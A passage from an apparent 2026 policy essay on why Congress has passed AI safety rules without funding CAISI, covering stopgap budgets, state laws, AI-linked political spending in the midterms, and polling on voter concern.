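Congress then failed to pass a normal budget. In September it passed a stopgap, a temporary law that mostly continues the previous year's spending. *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the stopgap also extended a law on sharing information about cyberattacks, but only until 11 December. By late November the House had passed three of the 12 regular spending bills and the Senate none, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). Agencies usually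 can't start anything new under a stopgap, so CAISI's increase has had to wait, along with other agencies' increases.

The bills under discussion give little sign that Congress is rushing to fund AI safety. The House committee's version, written in May, would cut NIST's research funding by $119 million, according to Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science* (2026). The Senate committee's version, released in November after the incidents and the election, would give NIST $1.1 billion overall, but the committee's summary lists no amount for CAISI.

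A stopgap funding bill can make exceptions for urgent programmes. In late November the White House sent Congress a list of exceptions for a new stopgap lasting until 31 March. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) describes part of the list, including $2 billion for Artemis, $5 billion for missile defence and more than $20 billion for submarines. It mentions nothing for AI safety, but the rest of the list might.

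### Rules without money

Lawmakers have been more willing to propose duties than to fund them. In November, Senate appropriators told the Treasury to brief them within 180 days on how AI models could exploit unknown security flaws in banks, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal*. This directive responds to the danger, but its only cost is that of a briefing.

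The FRONTIER Act is a larger proposal. Lau and colleagues say that Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting it to require more reporting of safety incidents, along with audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. The act would override only weaker state laws.

States have gone further than Congress, but they too have relied on rules rather than funding. A 2025 California law, for instance, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, so the companies bear most of the cost. On 3 November, 43 cities voted to restrict data centres, and Democrats won six more governorships and full control of six more states. Lau and colleagues expect states to move faster than Congress.

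The preference for rules is close to what the public has asked for. Polls have found large majorities in favor of safety standards, which companies would pay for, but pollsters have rarely asked about a bigger budget for the people who check compliance. A legislature could therefore pass strict rules and appropriate no money without contradicting those polls.

But the government needs inspectors to enforce rules. If a company submits 400 pages of test results, someone in government has to be able to tell whether the tests were any good. The 2005 asteroid law had a clear target and a willing agency, but it achieved little until it received funding.

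### What the political groups spent

Two networks of political groups spent heavily on AI in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation, has the backing of the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which wants stricter rules, gets part of its money from Anthropic. (It is not the London polling firm of the same name.)

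| Network | Spent on the midterms | Candidates elected |
|---|---|---|
| Public First | over $63m | 10 of 17 |
| Leading the Future | at least $54m | 41 of 48, with two races undecided |

These figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Together, the networks spent more than 11 times CAISI's annual budget to influence who would regulate AI.

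Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, which makes its high success rate less impressive. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most Republicans backed by AI groups lost, though that count presumably covers closer races. Leading the Future spent more than $4.1 million on Darline Graham, a Republican who lost a Senate race in a heavily Republican state. Its best-known victory came in June, when it spent $8 million to help defeat Alex Bores, the author of New York's AI law, in a Democratic primary for Congress. Public First spent $15 million supporting him.

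Neither result is strong evidence of what voters think about AI safety. Democrats did well across the country in November, and Bores lost a primary with several candidates, where voters could have had many reasons for their choice. Public First's spending is also weak evidence of public demand, since the money came from an AI company and wealthy people who already cared about the risk.

Leading the Future's behavior is more informative. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of election records, describes the AI groups as changing tactics because of a backlash in both parties. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that the analysis found the two largest networks put $50.7 million into the primaries and only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections. Leading the Future gives a different explanation, according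 to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. It says money has more effect in primaries because few voters know the candidates. Still, Brockman dropped a planned $25 million gift after OpenAI employees objected, and the group's only named Democratic donor said he would not give again.

Some of the politicians the group helped have also come out for regulation. It spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and now supports state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. He evidently thought voters' opinions mattered more than the donors', at least on rules that would cost the state government very little.

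### Did AI sway votes on 3 November?

AI probably influenced some races, mostly through opposition to data centres. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that this opposition helped shape key contests as Democrats won control of Congress. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and more than half said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidate.

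That last figure seems to contradict The Argument's survey from earlier in the year, in which only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues. Some of the difference may be real, because AI was in the news a great deal between the two polls. But the exit poll asked about AI by name and combined it with data centres. A voter could say yes because their electricity bill had gone up, without having heard of extinction risk. They could also say yes even if they had voted for the party they always vote for.

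Researchers could estimate how many votes the issue of AI changed by comparing places where candidates disagreed about it with similar places where they didn't. They could also show survey respondents pairs of invented candidates who differ on AI, taxes and abortion, and measure how often a candidate's position on AI changes which one respondents choose.

Jon Ossoff, who easily won his Senate race in Georgia, used his victory speech to attack technology billionaires who build bunkers while warning that AI could cause human extinction. The attack suited his campaign against the rich, and he may well mean it, but the speech doesn't show whether his voters wanted money for AI safety or were simply angry at billionaires.

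### Are politicians slow, or is demand shallow?

Politicians may just be slow to respond to public concern. The president writes the budget in winter for spending that begins the following October, so the July incidents came too late for the 2027 request. Congress then passed almost no budgets. Large majorities favour safety standards, and Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Joe Biden, expects members of Congress to be "much more frightened of being on the wrong side of voters" than of industry money, according to NDTV Profit. If he is right, the new Congress should act in 2027.

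AI safety rules may still be hard to pass. Most laws need 60 votes in the Senate, the Democrats will have 56, and Trump can veto what passes. Leading the Future only has to stop a bill at one of these points. Money for CAISI should be easier to get, because Congress has to pass spending bills eventually and $100 million is a tiny share of that spending.

The argument that demand is shallow is that politicians seem to have little fear of doing nothing. CAISI's budget stayed the same for three years, and no member of Congress appears to have lost a seat over it. Members who wanted to please worried voters could do so with hearings, briefings and rules for companies. If they had also expected to lose votes over the budget, they would probably have found $90 million for CAISI by December.

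I think politicians are right that few people will vote on AI safety funding, but people can be willing to pay for something that doesn't decide their vote. The Ohio nurse might gladly give a dollar a year for AI testing and never mention it to her congresswoman, because she has never heard of CAISI and cares more about her hospital. An extra $90 million would cost the average adult 34 cents. I would be surprised if Americans who tell pollsters that AI could destroy humanity valued better testing at less than that, provided they thought the tests would work.

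The politicians' caution is better evidence of public opinion when the sums are very large. Jones's suggestion of spending at least 1% of GDP would cost each adult more than $1,100 a year. Congress could not hide that much in a spending bill, and after what happened to the pandemic plan, its members have good reason to doubt that voters would accept it.
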